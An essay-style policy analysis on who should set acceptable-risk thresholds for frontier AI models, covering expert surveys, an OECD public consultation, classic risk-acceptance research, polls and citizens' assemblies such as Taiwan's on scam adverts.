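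A private standards body would face another problem, because the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private organisations. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency kept the final say. Hassabis's body would therefore be easier to defend in court if it ran the tests, recommended a decision, and left a federal agency to decide whether to block the model.

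## Asking the public and other stakeholders how much risk is acceptable

The American proposals deal mainly with who tests a model and who can block it. They leave open how to find out how much risk the public will accept. One way is to ask people. Patients' preferences have influenced some FDA decisions, and Americans can comment on what an environmental review should cover. AI developers have mostly not tried asking the public. For example, Stelling and colleagues scored one company's framework and found no evidence that the company had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

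### Why the people at risk should have a say

A developer that tests a model for a week instead of a month exposes people to more risk, including many who will never use the model or earn anything from it. Putting people at risk without their consent normally needs a good justification. Nobody can get individual consent from several billion people, so a public procedure has to substitute for it.

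The argument for asking the public supports giving people a say in how much risk is allowed, but it doesn't require giving each person a veto. If everyone could veto every risk, almost any activity could be blocked. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians without needing their consent, but they have to obey speed limits, and pedestrians can vote for the politicians who set them.

Whether people need to be consulted directly is also an open question. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set risk thresholds, and better incentives, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. In a democracy, regulators also answer to an elected government, which is a good reason to prefer them to companies. But voters can't hold officials to account for a limit they have never seen. The White House hasn't published the standard it uses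 to review frontier models, so it has a weaker claim to speak for the public than the US nuclear regulator, which held public meetings before adopting its safety goals.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits on acceptable risk from other industries or countries, which may be why so many allow each person a one-in-a-million risk of death per year. Maritime regulators calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a bad measure for AI, since it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries. When regulators copy a limit, they also copy someone else's judgement about what people will tolerate, which may never have been checked with the people concerned.

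### What experts think

The most detailed evidence on who should set limits for AI comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Of the 379 experts invited, most of whom belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and fewer than 130 people answered the ones about who should decide.

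| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **Who should set thresholds** | |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| **Who should give input** | |
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
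| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies, if they don't set the thresholds | 1.12 |
| The people most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The experts disagreed more strongly with leaving the decision to companies than with any other statement in the survey. Their support for panels is harder to interpret. The survey described a panel that might include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, which is easy to support because it leaves nobody out. The survey also didn't specify who would have the final say if the panel's members disagreed.

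A panel's membership could greatly affect its decisions. Private-sector experts slightly opposed using training compute to select models for further scrutiny (average −0.17), while everyone else supported it (average 0.79). A panel of company staff might therefore choose a different trigger for further scrutiny than a panel of academics would.

The low rating for the public may partly reflect who answered. About a quarter of the respondents worked in academia and a fifth in civil society, the two groups whose input the experts valued most. Some respondents also worried that members of the public, including those most affected, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

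The experts surveyed also rated possible bases for risk thresholds. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6. "Revealed preferences", meaning the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving, scored −0.02. The survey had a statement about surveying experts but none about basing thresholds on what the public says it would accept, so this result doesn't show that the experts wanted to ignore what people think. An average near zero could also hide a split between experts who liked the idea and experts who didn't.

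Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. The sample was small, respondents may have understood terms such as "risk threshold" differently, and the survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable by asking so much about them. Two-thirds of the respondents who gave a location lived in the US, the UK, France or Canada.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a second survey, in which 76 experts assessed 27 safety measures. Under one measure, a third party such as a regulator or standards body would set red lines, and crossing one would immediately halt a model's development or release. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. Their agreement doesn't show that they wanted outside control. Respondents were told to assume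 that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. Uuk and colleagues also warn that agreement isn't an endorsement, since the survey didn't fully consider costs. Only 8% of the respondents worked in industry, compared with 17% of the experts invited.

The two surveys' findings are fairly consistent. Experts think limits set from outside companies could work, and they don't trust companies to set limits alone. But both surveys covered only experts, so they can't show how much risk anyone else would accept.

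### A public consultation with 45 participants

The OECD ran a public consultation alongside its survey. From July 26 to October 1, 2024, anyone could log in to a comment page on its AI website and answer six open questions. The organisers advertised the consultation through a blog post, emails and LinkedIn, and 45 people took part.

Many of the participants were not ordinary members of the public. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and at least three participants had also answered the expert survey. The first question asked which publications on AI risk thresholds people had found useful. Two of the three most recommended papers had an author among the participants.

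The other questions, listed in the OECD's *Seeking your views*, were whether compute thresholds were appropriate, what other kinds of threshold would be valuable, how governments or companies could set and measure them, what should happen to a system that exceeded one, and what else the OECD should keep in mind. A nurse or a shopkeeper would have struggled to answer most of these, and none was about how much risk people would accept.

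The answers were useful as technical advice. Of the 45 participants, 25 argued that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, and 26 wanted compute thresholds to be used alongside other kinds. Fourteen suggested considering where a system is used and how many people it reaches, which most current triggers ignore. Twelve stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

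It's hard to find anything that changed as a direct result of the consultation. The OECD had promised only that the answers would inform further research and analysis. OECD (2025) records a presentation of the early findings to one of its expert groups, and the OECD's account of the AI Action Summit describes a further discussion among experts there. Anyone could respond to the consultation, but it asked specialist questions, which mostly specialists choose to answer.

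### What people accept and what they say they accept

Research on acceptable risk goes back to Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr, an American engineer, compared the deaths per hour of various activities with their benefits, which he estimated from what people spent on each activity or what it added to their income. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as the supply of electricity.

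In the earlier chatbot example, capping each person's risk at one in a million per year allowed 8,000 harms a year among 8 billion people and required about 20 million clean test sessions. If people who never use the chatbot should face only a thousandth of that risk, in line with Starr's ratio, the limit falls to about eight harms a year and the company needs about 20 billion sessions. Starr's ratio was rough and he wasn't studying software, but the example shows why it matters whether a limit is meant for users or for everyone.

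Starr's method assumes that people knew the risks they were taking and had reasonable alternatives. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus hasn't shown that the roads are safe enough. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their 76 participants, members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses, judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants thought most of these were too risky, which is strong evidence against treating risks as acceptable just because they exist. They would accept more risk in return for larger benefits, but wanted stricter standards for risks that were involuntary, unfamiliar or hard to control.

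Frontier AI has all three features for people who don't use it, so these people would probably want a strict limit. This is only a guess from a small, old study of other technologies, but it suggests that a limit copied from driving would be too lax.

### What polls about AI can and can't show

Polls find that Americans generally favour caution. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. Roughly seven in ten wanted independent experts to run safety tests. In 2023, 70% of voters polled by YouGov agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement a year later.

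These answers support testing by outsiders and some delay, but a regulator can't tell from them how much of either to require. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Someone who answers six is worried, but might accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster or reject even a 1-in-10-million chance.

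A bigger concern is that people's views may change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk.

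The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose between wide ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved the most, with nine raising their estimate afterwards and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

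The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. There was no comparison group, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted. Still, it would be unwise to base a safety limit on estimates that newcomers give after an hour with one persuasive speaker.

The survey also asked how large the risk was, but this is a factual question, and there is no particular reason to settle it by polling the public. Public input can help more in deciding how much risk to accept.

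### Four ways of asking

| Method | Who answers | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | A representative sample | Shows quickly how common a view is | People may never have thought about the question |
| Open consultation | Anyone who wants to | Finds facts and arguments that officials missed | Specialists and organised groups dominate |
| Citizens' assembly | A small group chosen partly by lottery | Gives people time to learn and argue | Expensive, and the organisers choose the briefing |
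| Preference study | Usually a sample of the affected group | Measures how people trade one thing for another | The choices are hypothetical |

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to recruit an assembly on scam adverts, many of which used AI-generated images of famous people. It picked a representative group of about 450 from the people who volunteered. They met online in small groups and broadly favoured making online platforms verify who was paying for an advert, which a law passed that July required. The government already wanted to act, so the assembly may have changed the details more than the outcome. Scam adverts are also much more familiar to most people than tests of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons.

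Audrey Tang, then digital minister, discussed citizens' assemblies with Frazier (2026) in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Other organisers have adapted the method to many subjects. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) repeatedly cites Stanford's deliberative polls, including one for Meta. In these polls, a random sample answers questions before and after a discussion. The EU has also held a citizens' panel, which met for three sessions, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The AI Office lacks a view of how much risk Europeans would accept when it judges a developer's limit, and a similar panel could provide one.

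A preference study would come closest to showing how much testing people want. Researchers could ask people to choose between a model released in January with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a major cyberattack and the same model released in April with a 1-in-2,000 chance. By varying the dates and risks, they could estimate how long people would wait for a given reduction in risk. If most people would wait three months to halve a 1-in-1,000 risk but not a 1-in-100,000 risk, a regulator would know roughly at what level of risk they think further testing is no longer worth the delay.

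Most studies of AI haven't asked people how much risk is acceptable. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) notes that researchers have measured how risky Germans consider 71 uses of AI, but argues that researchers know little about how people weigh those risks against the benefits. The paper looks at two legal uses, consultation and mediation, a much narrower problem than releasing a frontier model.

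### Are the answers good enough to use?

Critics can cite the Harvard event as proof that public opinion is too unstable to guide policy. The best reply is that most of the audience did not change their minds, and that people should do so when they learn something. Organisers can reduce any one speaker's influence by giving opposing experts equal time, and can repeat the survey months later to see which answers last. A regulator could then rely only on the later answers.

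Framing is harder to deal with. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When people read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When a second group was told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. The chatbot's limit could likewise be accurately described as leaving 99.9999% of 100 million users unharmed each year, or as seriously harming about two of them every week.

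Framing also affects experts, including doctors choosing between treatments, so leaving the decision to experts wouldn't avoid its effects. Researchers can give different people different versions of the question and measure how much the answers differ. If one version leads to a limit of 50 harms a year and another to 200, the public has still ruled out 10,000. That would be useful because the limits regulators accept in other industries differ by a factor of 100,000 or more.

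The objection about knowledge is strongest for very small numbers. In a well-known American study from the early 1990s, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people barely distinguish between 2,000 birds and 200,000, they may not distinguish between a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-100-million risk either. A regulator that simply asked people for an acceptable level of risk would probably get a meaningless number.

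A public consultation could ask questions that people can reasonably answer without understanding how a language model works. For example, it could ask whether AI should be safer than flying or only safer than driving, though the organisers would need to offer several such comparisons because the choice of comparison can influence the answer. It could also ask whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that each kill one. Dutch nuclear regulators think the single large accident is much worse. Under their rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people is acceptable only if it is 100 times less likely. Experts could then use the public's answers to work out how many tests a model needs.

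Even good answers will conflict, and averaging them can hide the views of a minority who would suffer most. Regulators sometimes respond by protecting some groups more strictly. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet tighter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. For AI, a regulator might need a stricter limit for harms that fall mainly on children, even if most adults are content with a looser one.

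### Who gets asked, and who listens

Organised interests can easily dominate a consultation. Before California passed SB 53, a group of experts published a draft report on frontier AI and invited feedback. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts more than 60 submissions, the vast majority from academia, business and civil society groups, with at least a quarter from each of the three. This mix may be fine for improving a technical report, which was the purpose, but it is little evidence of what Californians in general would accept.

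*Lost in Translation* (2025) found similar problems when it compared how Australia, Colombia and the US had asked for comments on AI risks. None of the three made much effort to hear from a wide range of people, and officials did little to respond to the comments they received. Choosing participants by lottery and paying them would help bring in a wider range of people. But an organiser could still pick friendly experts or a convenient question, so a company that wants to release a model shouldn't run the process.

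Solving the second problem requires regulators to respond to an assembly's advice. A regulator that rejects the advice could have to publish its reasons, and the assembly could meet again to assess them. Without something like this, officials can consult the public and then do what they had already planned. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds through deliberation among many kinds of stakeholders, but deliberation has little value if the people who set the final number can ignore it.

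People in other countries are the hardest to include. The American nuclear regulator could define whom it was protecting by distance, using people within one mile of a plant for one of its goals and within 50 miles for the other. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit for AI may need to cover the whole world, since a cyberattack can hit any connected system. But the governments best placed to impose one on frontier developers answer mainly to their own voters.

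*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. A global assembly would be fairer than asking only Americans or Europeans. But if 1,000 members were chosen in proportion to population, only about 40 would be American. The US government is therefore unlikely to let such a body decide when American companies can release their products.

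Consulting people abroad wouldn't necessarily lead to more testing. When Wyeth withdrew its rotavirus vaccine, children in poor countries lost a vaccine whose benefits might well have outweighed its risks for them. People with no doctor nearby might likewise accept a less thoroughly tested medical chatbot than Americans would, but object just as strongly to a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital. A regulator could fairly cheaply include people from other countries in its surveys and publish their answers separately, so that it would know what they wanted even if it overruled them.
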